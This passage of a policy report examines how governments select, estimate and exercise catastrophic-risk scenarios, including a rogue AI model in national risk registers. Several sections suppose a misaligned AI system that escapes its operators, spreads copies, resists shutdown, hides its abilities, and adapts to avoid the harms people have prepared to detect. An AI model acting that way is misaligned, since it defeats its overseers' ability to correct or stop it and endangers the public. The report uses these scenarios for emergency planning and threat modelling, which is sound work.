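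which is exactly at the floor. If two of the guesses could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the answer could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. An official could defend including the scenario or leaving it out. The guidance also lets officials set a risk aside, "under review", because there is too little evidence to assess it.

The severe version might avoid the floor if it counted as malicious. Officials would then ask about intent, capability and vulnerability. Tests of AI models can provide evidence of capability, and an audit of the developer's security can do the same for vulnerability. Intent is harder to judge, because the rules seem to be written for people. The case would clearly be malicious if a foreign intelligence service had helped the model to escape. If the model escaped on its own, one official might treat it as an attack and another as an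 industrial accident.

The choice also changes how far ahead officials look. A malicious risk is easier to justify without a number, but officials assess it over only two years, which for the 2026 register means until about mid-2028. Defences that take years to build, such as those in the SL5 standard, may not be ready in time if the government waits until a threat falls within that period.

A short time horizon can also lower AI's ranking for reasons unrelated to how bad the outcome would be. In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026 chapter 1* (2026), adverse outcomes of AI ranked only 30th over a two-year horizon. The report attributes this to respondents seeing these risks as fairly distant or as part of more current ones, such as misinformation and armed conflict between states.

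The rule against listing risks with similar consequences is probably the hardest to satisfy. The group that considers new risks asks whether a scenario has unique consequences and, if not, whether it is much more likely than the listed risks it resembles. A national power outage is already listed. Hospitals need the same backup generators whether a storm or an AI system cuts the power, so a separate entry for outages caused by AI might add little for them.

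But the government would have to respond to the cause differently. It would need to find the copies, get cloud providers in several countries to shut down machines, and stop the system from spreading again while engineers restored the power. A plan for an ordinary power outage includes none of this. The rule should compare what responders have to do as well as how a disaster affects the public.

### AI as a chronic risk

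Before any of this, a department would have to propose the escaped model as an acute risk. The UK Government currently classes AI as a chronic risk, and its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, has a chapter on AI as one of 26 long-term challenges. The 2023 methodology, however, described AI as having implications for both chronic and acute risks.

Calling AI a chronic risk is reasonable when the concern is job losses, dependence on a few companies, or a slow decline in the quality of public information. An emergency team can't do much about these. But an escaped model fits the government's own definition of an acute risk.

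The two classes overlap. The chronic analysis has chapters on state threats and climate change, and the main register has separate entries for attacks by states and for floods. Officials who update the register must explain how chronic risks, including AI, affect acute events. This brings AI in as something that makes another risk worse, but does not give it an entry as the cause of an emergency, with a department responsible for the response.

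The register already includes an emergency whose exact cause nobody knows. Its pandemic entry covers "disease X", an unknown pathogen, and assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms. Officials could write a similar entry for an AI system that its operators cannot shut down, without guessing which company built it or how it escaped.

In a parliamentary question in February 2026, the government was asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not promise to include them. He said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. The 2026 edition still treats AI as a chronic risk, and none of the new entries described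 in its guide is about loss of control.

The government has considered the case and given it to a department that knows about AI, which is much better than forgetting it. But a place on the national assessment has practical consequences that a departmental list may lack. Local emergency planners receive a version of the assessment and use it to write their own plans. According to a progress report by the UK Government (2025), a national risk whose impact rises sharply becomes a priority for exercises. The Cabinet Office has also written a central plan for each risk it rates as catastrophic, and these plans include when it should take over the response.

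Mengesha and colleagues think that, because AI is labelled a chronic risk, Britain's only current route for preparing for an AI emergency is the National Capabilities Assessment, a review of 23 general response capabilities. That review could reveal a shortage of cyber specialists, for example, but would be less likely to reveal that nobody has authority to order a shutdown unless someone tested it against a scenario that required one.

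In another answer, Jarvis described the register's cut-off loosely. He said that the register covers acute events "likely to occur over the next two-five years" (Jarvis 2025, in *Climate Change*). Most people would take "likely" to mean a better than even chance, but the register's highest likelihood band starts at 25 percent, and the government says that all the risks in the register are relatively unlikely. A department that took the minister's wording literally would propose almost nothing.

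### Switzerland and the United States

Other governments have chosen different cut-offs. Swiss civil protection planners rate deliberate attacks by how plausible they are, and estimate frequency only for accidents and natural hazards. They also describe three versions of each hazard and use the middle one for comparisons, so the extreme version is recorded but does not determine the ranking. Hilton adds that Switzerland sends its whole assessment to an academic institute for a second opinion, so someone outside government can question what is missing.

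The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 selects risks by severity. It requires the government to assess those that could seriously set back human civilisation or cause extinction, looking 30 years ahead. RAND's 2024 assessment under the law covered six: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and sudden, severe climate change. An assessment like this can't help a county decide how many ambulances to buy, but its long horizon keeps planners from excluding the worst cases before examining them, as they might with a short one.

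Britain could keep its present register for emergencies that might occur in the next few years and add a short list like the American one, with its own rules. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers a longer period, but it deals with long-running pressures, so a sudden AI catastrophe in the 2030s could still be missing from both it and the register.

### Why planners should leave things out

Each risk in the British assessment takes so much work that a list of a thousand could not be checked properly. For each one, a department consults experts, writes a worst-case scenario, estimates its likelihood and scores its impact on seven dimensions, from deaths to international relations. A senior official then has to approve the result.

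Planning for listed risks can also help the country prepare for risks without their own entry. Hargreaves explains that, for each consequence, the government bases its planning on the listed risk that would produce the most severe version. In 2019, the figure used for deaths was 820,000, from pandemic influenza. If the country can cope with the worst listed blackout, it can probably cope with a blackout caused by an escaped AI model. This is a good reason to leave out many AI scenarios, but it applies only to consequences that a listed risk also produces.

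Common rules also make comparison fairer. If one department could submit the worst case it could imagine while another submitted an ordinary bad year, ministers would give too much money to the first. Removing the limits would make it easier for departments to exaggerate or play down risks to influence priorities, which Hilton's interviewees worried they already do.

The security expert Bruce Schneier made a broader case against extreme scenarios in a 2010 essay, *Worst-Case Thinking*. He described people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. They consider the danger but not the downsides of avoiding it, and they expect others to prove the disaster is impossible. The method can also support opposite policies. A new nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it the country might run out of electricity and collapse.

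Schneier's point about downsides applies to AI. A government worried about escaped models might want a switch that turns off every large data centre in the country. Hospitals, banks and emergency services rely on those data centres, and a hostile state that gained control of the switch would have a powerful weapon. A planner who thinks only about the escaped model could make the country less safe.

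Fear can also make people ignore how unlikely something is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called "probability neglect" in a 2002 article. In one experiment he discussed, people said they would pay about $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the threat was losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18, which suggests that people largely ignored the odds only when they thought about pain. A vivid story about an AI takeover could have the same effect on a minister. Sunstein still supported extra precautions against catastrophes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), as long as governments also considered what the precautions would cost.

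Philosophers discuss a more extreme version of the problem, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. You are almost sure the stranger is lying. But if you judge the offer by multiplying the reward by its probability, the stranger can always persuade you by promising more.

A planner who ranks scenarios by expected deaths can run into the same trouble. A 1 in 100 chance of 10,000 deaths gives 100 expected deaths. A one in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion people gives only eight, so it ranks lower. But if the scenario's supporters also count 10 trillion future people who would never be born, the expected loss rises to about 10,000 lives, and the scenario goes to the top of the list without any new evidence that it could happen. Planners can prevent this by leaving out scenarios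 that fall below a minimum likelihood.

The US National Planning Scenarios show the danger of giving frightening cases too much attention. Twelve of the 15 were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the set dates from the mid-2000s but kept shaping the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. Replacing the 12 terrorist attacks with 12 rogue AI systems would repeat the mistake.

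A minimum likelihood might not have corrected the American set, since several of the attacks may well have been likely enough to meet it. Britain's rule against scenarios with similar consequences would have helped more, because it would have merged some of them. That rule makes it hard to include an escaped AI model, but it is worth keeping, with a change so that it compares responses as well as consequences.

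### When nobody knows the likelihood

All these arguments are stronger when planners have a decent idea of how likely a case is. Hilton's main objection to the British floor is that planners don't have this for new or poorly understood risks, so the rule makes officials exclude cases based on very speculative numbers. He says good practice in private companies is to avoid relying heavily on such estimates. He also points out that some very unlikely disasters could kill millions of people in the UK but be fairly cheap to prepare for.

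Hilton's evidence includes mistakes about ordinary hazards. British officials added volcanic ash to their assessment only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s showed that it was a serious danger. They first included disinformation in the 2020 register, after false stories had led people to attack 5G phone masts. If officials missed a hazard with centuries of records, they will probably find it harder to judge one with none. Hilton's evidence comes partly from only 12 interviews with civil servants, and he still considers the British process very good by international standards.

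The Lords committee had similar doubts about relying on a list of separate risks. One of its witnesses, the cyber security professor Tim Watson, said listing specific dangers is useful, but preparing too narrowly for them can damage a country's general ability to cope. The government has accepted part of the criticism. It planned to start reviewing the assessment method in late 2025, and has begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to examine how well the country could respond to a wider range of scenarios. Officials would still have to decide how wide that range should be.

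Pascal's mugging is a poor argument for dropping AI scenarios whose likelihood is unknown, because the problem with the mugger's promise is its tiny probability. Mengesha and colleagues note that in some forecasts, severe AI risks are well above the British floor. If a sceptic gives one of these risks a probability of one in a billion without evidence, that number is no better than an unsupported claim that 10 trillion future people are at stake. It can unfairly remove a case from the list, just as an unsupported estimate of harm can unfairly put one at the top.

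Sarma and colleagues propose that planners concentrate on scenarios that are plausible and consequential and that require preparation, especially where preparation is inadequate. This test doesn't need an exact probability. They compare it to military planning for a war over Taiwan or another attack like September 11. Governments make full plans for these events even if they think them unlikely. They also argue that plans for difficult scenarios often provide tools that work in easier ones.

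This test avoids Schneier's main complaint, since planners can prepare for a case without treating it as certain. The escaped AI model passes all three parts. The test's weakness is the word "plausible", which can hide disagreements that would be visible if planners had to give numbers. An official who finds rogue AI ridiculous will call it implausible, and the test gives no way to settle the argument. Thousands of scenarios could also pass, so planners would still have to choose among them.

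### A test for excluding a case

Planners can combine the best parts of these approaches in four questions. A "yes" to any of them is a good reason to leave a case out of an emergency planning set.

1. **Does established evidence rule it out?** It isn't enough that the case sounds like science fiction. Somebody should be able to name the step that cannot happen.
2. **Is even the highest credible estimate of its likelihood below the cut-off?** Planners should write down a range. If the top of the range is above the cut-off, they do not know that the case is too unlikely.
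3. **Does another case in the set require the same response?** Planners should compare who would have to act, how quickly and with what powers, as well as the damage.
4. **Would preparation make no difference?** If so, the case belongs with the people responsible for preventing it, and not with emergency responders.

Planners can leave out a one-kilometre-wide asteroid under the second question. One hits Earth roughly every 500,000 years, based on craters and telescope surveys, so the yearly chance is about a fifth of the British floor. They can leave out a second hostile state stealing the same AI model by the same route under the third question, and an AI system that nobody could stop under the fourth. The severe version of the escaped AI model stays in because no evidence rules it out, the top of the range for its estimated likelihood is far above the floor, it needs a different response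 from a normal blackout, and a country that had arranged a quick shutdown would do better than one that hadn't.

Planners are most likely to misuse the fourth question, because "nothing would help" is a convenient answer for a department with no plan. Someone outside the department should try to think of a useful measure before planners leave the case out. For example, even if no one could stop the system, an early warning might give other countries time to disconnect their own systems.

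If too many cases remain, planners can keep the ones for which they are least prepared and limit how many come from any one type of threat. Such a limit would have prevented the American set from having 12 terrorism scenarios. Planners should record the rest as cases they had no room for, because calling them "too unlikely" would mislead later readers.

The record of an exclusion can be short. This is an example for the AI system that nobody could stop:

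| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | An AI system resists every attempt to shut it down and takes control of essential services. |
| Reason for exclusion | No emergency response that we know of would change the outcome. |
| Likelihood | No estimate. It did not affect the decision. |
| Disagreement | One reviewer thinks that early isolation of data centres could work. |
| Who has the case now | The department responsible for preventing loss of control. |
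| What would bring it back | A credible response plan, or tests showing that AI systems have become much harder to shut down. |
| Next review | In six months, or sooner if a much more capable model appears. |

The British system already does part of this by keeping a category of risks under review. It gives five reasons for putting a risk there: too little impact to challenge central government, too low a likelihood, a more likely risk with a similar impact, too specific a description, or too little evidence. The last reason differs greatly from the others because a lack of evidence is a reason to gather more, not a finding about the risk. Risks put there for that reason therefore need an earlier review date and somebody with a budget to investigate them.

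Governments may have to keep some of these records secret. They could still publish the name of each excluded case and the reason for excluding it, which would reveal little to an opponent and let outside experts point out mistakes. When a case moves to another organisation's register, as loss of control has in Britain, it should stay on the original record until that organisation confirms that it has a plan.

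## Estimating the likelihood of hostile and unforeseen events

Once planners have chosen their scenarios, they may be asked how likely each one is. This is hard to estimate for strong hostile actors and harder for catastrophes that nobody has described, but researchers have produced numbers. Some ask large groups of experts, some multiply together estimates for the parts of an attack, and some want insurers to price disasters invented by writers.

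### The 2022 extinction tournament

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on particular dangers and 80 "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events over short periods. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

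The table gives the median answers for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe meant an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of discussion did not close the gap. In a later project, the institute chose 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

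The disagreement matters less for some decisions than it seems to. Spread evenly over 78 years, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the minimum likelihood in the British guidance. The experts' figure is nearly 40 times the minimum. An official applying that rule would keep extinction by AI on the list whichever group was right. The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, though, and if most of it falls after 2050, the annual figure for the next few years could be below the minimum.

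The main questions sorted disasters by cause, such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Neither hostile states nor hostile AI had a separate category, although the nuclear questions came close to one for hostile states. Hostile AI wasn't separate because the AI category would include both a state that used AI to kill a tenth of humanity and an AI system that did so against everyone's wishes.

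The forecasters were not asked about "other causes" separately, but they could include them in their estimates of the total risk. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to a little under half of their 1 percent total, and natural causes add almost nothing. The medians for individual causes don't have to add up to the median for the total, so the remainder is not a proper estimate of the risk from unnamed causes. Still, these forecasters seem to have allowed more for unnamed causes than the people who looked at the shortened fault tree.

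### What the scoring can and cannot settle

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

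This makes the superforecasters' low figures for AI risk look a bit less reliable, since people who expect slow progress have less reason to worry. But it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. AI can improve quickly without killing anyone, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 60 times the real amount.

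The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about any of the long-term risks. A government therefore can't use the accuracy scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule of always predicting no change. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Scores on such questions are the least helpful to planners, because someone who always predicts that no major attack will occur will score very well until one does. Combining the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so a planner who wants a number should at least combine forecasts from more than one person.

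### Biological attacks and the Delphi study

The institute has also studied whether AI makes biological disasters more likely. In 2025 it asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory.

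Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts like these because they show what the experts think particular measures would achieve. But "an epidemic that people cause" could be a laboratory accident, a terrorist attack or a state's weapon. The safeguards would probably do much more against a terrorist than against a state with its own laboratories, and the combined figure doesn't show that difference.

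*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers many more dangers. It reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over five years. They estimated how severe the risks they knew about would be, first if governments and companies carried on as they were, and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the danger.

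The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if no new efforts were made. AI with dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyber attacks at 21 percent. With pragmatic efforts, both estimates fell to 12 percent. The estimate for AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with what people want, fell from about 17 percent to 9 percent, and no risk fell below 5 percent.

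These figures are far higher than the tournament's, but they use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues count an event that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, whereas a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The top of the Delphi scale therefore has the same weakness as the British impact score, since a year of very large financial losses and the end of humanity both get a 5. The 24 probabilities also shouldn't be added together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one event could belong to several categories. The experts did not estimate that overall chance.

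The table shows how the three studies treated the hard cases.

| Study | Hostile states | Hostile AI | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction tournament, 2022 | No category. Nuclear war comes closest. | No category. The AI questions also cover people who use AI as a weapon. | No category, but the total leaves room for them. |
| AI and biological risk, 2025 | No category. States, terrorists and accidents share one figure. | No category. | No category. |
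| Delphi study, late 2025 | No category. "Weapons and cyberattacks" also includes criminals and terrorists. | Yes, under "AI misalignment", though "dangerous capabilities" overlaps with it. | No category. |

The 24 risks in the Delphi study came from an earlier review of 74 frameworks, which together listed 1,725 risks. Most of these fitted into the 24 categories. The categories organise previously identified risks thoroughly, but the experts had nowhere to record a worry that didn't fit. A 25th question about all other risks would have let them do so, and would have taken each expert a few minutes.

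Questions about hostile states are hard to include in forecasting tournaments because the answers need to be checked later, and a state that steals an AI model will try to hide the theft. If no theft has come to light by 2030, the organisers won't know whether to score the question as "no". An AI system that hides its abilities creates the same problem. Organisers could instead ask what an independent investigation would conclude, or what the visible consequences will be. Otherwise, tournaments will tend to favour events that are easy to verify, which strong opponents try to avoid causing.

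### Multiplying the parts of an attack

A planner can make a hostile actor explicit by estimating each part of its campaign separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to do this at the AI safety organisation SaferAI. They choose a scenario, break it into quantities that experts can estimate, and work out the risk without AI. Then they decide which test results would show that AI could help, estimate how much it would help, and combine everything into an overall figure. The core of the method is one multiplication:

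expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

Here is an invented example for a country's payment systems.

| | Criminal groups | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 20 | 1 |
| Attempts by each per year | 5 | 1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 30% |
| Damage from each success | $50 million | $20 billion |
| Expected yearly damage | $100 million | $6 billion |

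The criminals make 99 percent of the attempts, but the state accounts for about 98 percent of the expected damage. Leaving out the state lowers the total expected damage from $6.1 billion to $100 million. This omission matters even if the estimate for the state is inaccurate, because the state's chance of success would have to be only 0.5 percent, instead of 30 percent, for its expected damage to equal that of the criminals.

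The omission would also be hard to notice. The criminals succeed about twice a year, so the country would soon have records to check that part of the estimate against. But there is a 34 percent chance that the state won't succeed even once in three years, and during that time a model with only criminals would look right and adding the state would look alarmist. The state's $6 billion a year is also only an average, so it would never show up in the records as a yearly loss, which would be either nothing or $20 billion.

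Estimating an attack's chance of success takes most of the work. Murray and colleagues divide the attack into steps, all of which must succeed, and ask for the chance of each step given that the previous one worked. If an attack has five steps with an 80 percent chance each, it has a 33 percent chance of succeeding overall. If AI raises each step to 90 percent, the overall chance rises to 59 percent. An expert who thinks only about the attack as a whole might not expect fairly small improvements in each step to nearly double its chance of success.

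### Nine models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. They cover all five of RAND's attacker classes, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to a leading state running a top-priority spying operation. In two of the scenarios, attackers of the second-highest class sabotage infrastructure. The set includes strong states but not hostile AI, because the attackers in every scenario are people using AI as a tool.

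The AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur email fraud, because AI helps personalise messages and research victims. Expected damage rose again when the researchers assumed an AI system that could complete every task in two tests of hacking ability. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. In some scenarios it mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more likely to work. The October 2025 results are already old, so the estimates for the stronger AI are probably the better guide now.

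Oddly, the expected damage from the leading state's spying fell when the state got AI. The explanation was that the tools of the time might mislead skilled operators or get in their way. This is possible, but a capable intelligence service could stop using a tool that made its work worse. Murray and colleagues also attribute the result to the estimates with AI having narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those without it.

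Narrowing an estimate's range can greatly lower its average when rare cases cause most of the damage. Suppose an operation usually costs the victim $1 million, but one in 100 costs $1 billion. The average is about $11 million. An estimator who gives a range around $1 million and forgets the rare case will underestimate the average by more than 90 percent. Strong hostile actors do much of their harm in rare cases, so this mistake will distort estimates of the harm they do more than estimates for ordinary criminals.

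Murray and colleagues invited 43 cyber security experts to make estimates, and nine accepted. Those nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required up to 50 estimates from each person per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for anything implausible.

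The researchers could compare the language model's estimates with people's only for the ransomware scenario. The two were close on the chances of success, within 6 percent on average. But the model's estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower, and the human experts expected far larger increases in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. All the figures for strong states therefore come from a model that gave much lower estimates of scale and damage than people did in the only scenario where the two were compared. Nobody knows the true figures, so the model may have been right, but I would not take its results as reassurance about states.

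Murray and colleagues favoured scenarios based on attacks that had been common in the past, and dropped those where they expected AI to make little difference. That makes sense for a study of how much risk AI adds, but a government that used these scenarios to estimate its total risk would miss attacks that a state has prepared but never used. The study also measures damage only in money, so it counts deaths from a hospital's failure only to the extent that someone has given them a dollar value.

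Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree. Two experts who both call the danger "significant" may never discover that they disagree, but if one expects $50 million in damage and the other expects $5 billion, they can find out whether they differ about the number of attackers or about how long a power cut would last.

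### Dark speculation

Both methods described so far need an initial list of dangers. Carpenter and colleagues propose a method called dark speculation, which adds dangers to the list and estimates their risks at the same time. They want to counter what the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb named the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what already has.

The instructions for the Atlanta car bomb exercise for American insurers specify a street corner, a date and a time, and say that the wind would carry the radioactive material about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers must estimate the damage to property, the income that businesses would lose, and the medical claims of people at work in the area. This detail lets each insurer look up which buildings and employers it covers. With a vaguer scenario, such as "a terrorist attack in a large city", each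 company would imagine a different event, and the government could not sensibly add up their estimates.

Carpenter and colleagues turn this into a repeating process:

1. An agency's writers produce one detailed catastrophe, including who does what and in which order.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
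3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined catastrophes into a total.
5. It publishes the story and the new total.
6. The writers produce another catastrophe, and the process repeats.

The stories should include at least one point where a different decision would have prevented the loss. For an escaped AI model, this might be when a cloud company accepts a large order from a customer it hasn't checked. The underwriters can then estimate the loss with and without the check, and the government learns something it can act on.

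Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to control exaggeration. A writer has an incentive to make the story frightening, but an underwriter who had no part in it can judge its probability to be close to zero. This works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues also consider the case where they aren't, in which a single panicky estimate could push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology, and an analyst who had never speculated at all might make a better decision.

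### The loss formula and the analyst who uses only history

The mathematics is standard in insurance. Total losses up to time t are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes of a given type arrive at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. For the hostile state in the earlier example, λ is 0.3 and ξ is $20 billion, which again gives $6 billion. SaferAI's method splits λ into actors, attempts and chance of success, so the two approaches fit together well. The full model also has a term for gradual changes, which dark speculation deliberately ignores.

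An analyst who uses only history estimates the rate as the number of past events divided by the number of years. Carpenter and colleagues let this analyst notice each imagined danger anyway with some probability π, perhaps by reading the news. Compared with the total from dark speculation, the analyst's estimate for each imagined danger is then too low by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

If the analyst has a 10 percent chance of thinking of the hostile state, the average shortfall is 0.9 × $6 billion, or $5.4 billion a year. The total is the sum of the shortfalls for all the imagined dangers. The advantage of speculating shrinks if the other analyst gets better at noticing dangers over time.

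This result is less impressive than it looks because the formula compares the historian's total with the speculator's, not with the true one. Whoever considers more dangers gets the higher total, and the lower one counts as biased. If the underwriters' λ is ten times too high, most of the historian's "bias" is good judgement. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the estimated losses but assume that the mistakes average out to zero. That seems optimistic for a process built on vivid stories, given the evidence behind support theory that naming a danger makes it seem more likely.

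The historian in this comparison also uses an unusually poor method. If no attack has happened in ten years, the historical formula gives a rate of zero with zero uncertainty, so the analyst would be completely certain that the danger did not exist. No competent statistician would conclude that from ten years without an attack. It would be fairer to compare against someone who used the same records but acknowledged how little can be inferred from them.

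The Atlanta exercise also doesn't show that underwriters can do the whole job. In it, insurers mainly estimate what the attack would cost, which they can work out from their own contracts, but not how likely it is. Dark speculation needs both estimates. Judging whether a state or an AI system will attack takes different expertise from judging which offices lie downwind, so the group of underwriters would need to include intelligence officers and AI researchers, some of whom might have helped to write the stories.

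Another assumption is that one catastrophe doesn't change the likelihood of the next. Carpenter and colleagues admit that real attacks may come in a series, for instance after somebody finds a new weakness in widely used software. This can leave the average annual loss unchanged while making the worst year much worse. Suppose that instead of a 30 percent chance of one $20 billion attack each year, there is a 10 percent chance of three. The expected loss is still $6 billion, but a bad year costs $60 billion, and emergency teams have to handle three crises at once.

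### Opponents who learn

A constant rate λ is a better model of storms than of opponents who adapt. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned AI system could change its behaviour according to what people have imagined and prepared to detect, and could prefer harmful actions that nobody has thought of yet. In that case, λ depends partly on whether the opponent has read the scenario.

Publication, the fifth step of the process, then becomes an information hazard. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the speculation private, and accept that this would make scenarios harder to share and combine. They also argue that random timing may fairly describe a scheming AI system, because such a system would not want its past behaviour to reveal when it will act next.

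That argument is partly right about timing, but it doesn't justify a constant rate. An opponent that expects to lose will wait, so years without an incident could mean either that it has no hostile intentions or that it isn't ready. The danger might jump when it gets a new ability or more access, and a single estimate for the whole period would be too high before the jump and too low afterwards. Asking the underwriters for separate estimates would be better, such as one for an AI system with an ordinary engineer's permissions and one for the same system with an administrator's.

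Planners could also estimate the expected loss under each defence both with and without the opponent knowing about it. Suppose the country in the earlier example buys a monitoring system that would stop 80 percent of the state's attacks if the state were unaware of it, but only 20 percent if it knew. The chance of a successful attack would fall from 30 percent to 6 percent in the first case, with an expected loss of $1.2 billion, and to 24 percent in the second, with an expected loss of $4.8 billion. A planner who used only the lower figure would think the system had almost solved the problem. Even the higher figure could be too low, because the state might switch to a different target.

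Estimates are still worth making when opponents learn. Getting around a defence takes an attacker time and money, and the attempt may fail. Many hostile actors also never read the reports. But analysts should state what the opponent knows alongside each probability, just as they give a date with a forecast.

### Putting a number on what nobody has imagined

Dark speculation identifies previously unimagined catastrophes one at a time, but it doesn't estimate how many remain. Carpenter and colleagues treat the remaining ones as outside their model, and warn that people who have speculated a lot may become overconfident about them. A team that has priced 200 catastrophes could easily believe it had covered nearly everything.

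Their rule for when to stop has the same gap. The agency should pay for another round as long as the expected benefit, including any new ideas for prevention, is greater than the cost of writing and pricing the story. But the benefit depends on a catastrophe nobody has thought of yet, so the agency would have to guess from recent rounds. If the last ten stories hardly changed the total, the next one probably won't either, unless the writers have all been imagining similar catastrophes.

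The tournament suggests a rough way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from causes that planners haven't listed. Planners could ask one group for the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, and a separate group for the chance of each listed cause. If the first group says 9 percent and the listed causes come to 6 percent after allowing for overlaps, the remaining 3 percent is an estimate for everything else. Separate groups matter because people who have just seen the list will tend to make their total fit it.

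The remainder would probably be too low. Support theory suggests that the separate estimates for the listed causes would be too high, so they could add up to 9 percent or more. A remainder of zero would then result from how the planners asked the question, and would not be evidence that the list was complete.

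## Running an exercise against a capable opponent

An exercise can partly show whether officials could cope with an attack by a hostile state, but only if the opponent has a real chance of beating them. An estimate of how often such a state might attack can't show this. In many of the published exercises about AI, nobody plays the opponent. The organisers write its moves in advance, and the moves stay the same whatever the defenders do.

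### The general who won too early

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a US military exercise that combined computer simulation with thousands of real troops and cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the hostile side, an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf. He expected the Americans to listen in on his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When the American fleet approached, he struck first and sank 16 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

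The organisers restored the fleet and continued with tighter limits on what Van Riper could do. For example, they stopped him from firing on the aircraft that brought in American troops. He gave up command partway through, and the Americans won. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, later acknowledged in its report that it had constrained the hostile side so tightly that the ending was effectively scripted.

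Restarting made sense for the troops, who had come to practise and would otherwise have had nothing to do for the rest of the exercise. But the exercise was also supposed to test new ways of fighting, and the restrictions ruined it as a test. Van Riper complained that commanders would treat the final result as proof that the new methods worked.

Organisers can restart a game without misleading anyone if they record the first result and report it separately from later results. They should also find out why the hostile side won, since the cause might be a flaw in the simulation rather than in the defence.

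### Who moves the opponent, and how freely

A script gives every group of players the same crisis, so organisers can compare what different groups do. But a scripted opponent can't adapt to take advantage of a mistake. If the defenders forget to protect their backup communications, the opponent will attack those communications only if the writers put that attack in the script.

A person who plays the hostile actor freely can exploit a mistake the defenders make, but each game then goes differently and the result depends heavily on that person's skill. One compromise is to script the opening and then let the hostile player take over. Another is to write several versions of the next turn and let an umpire pick the one that best fits the defenders' decisions.

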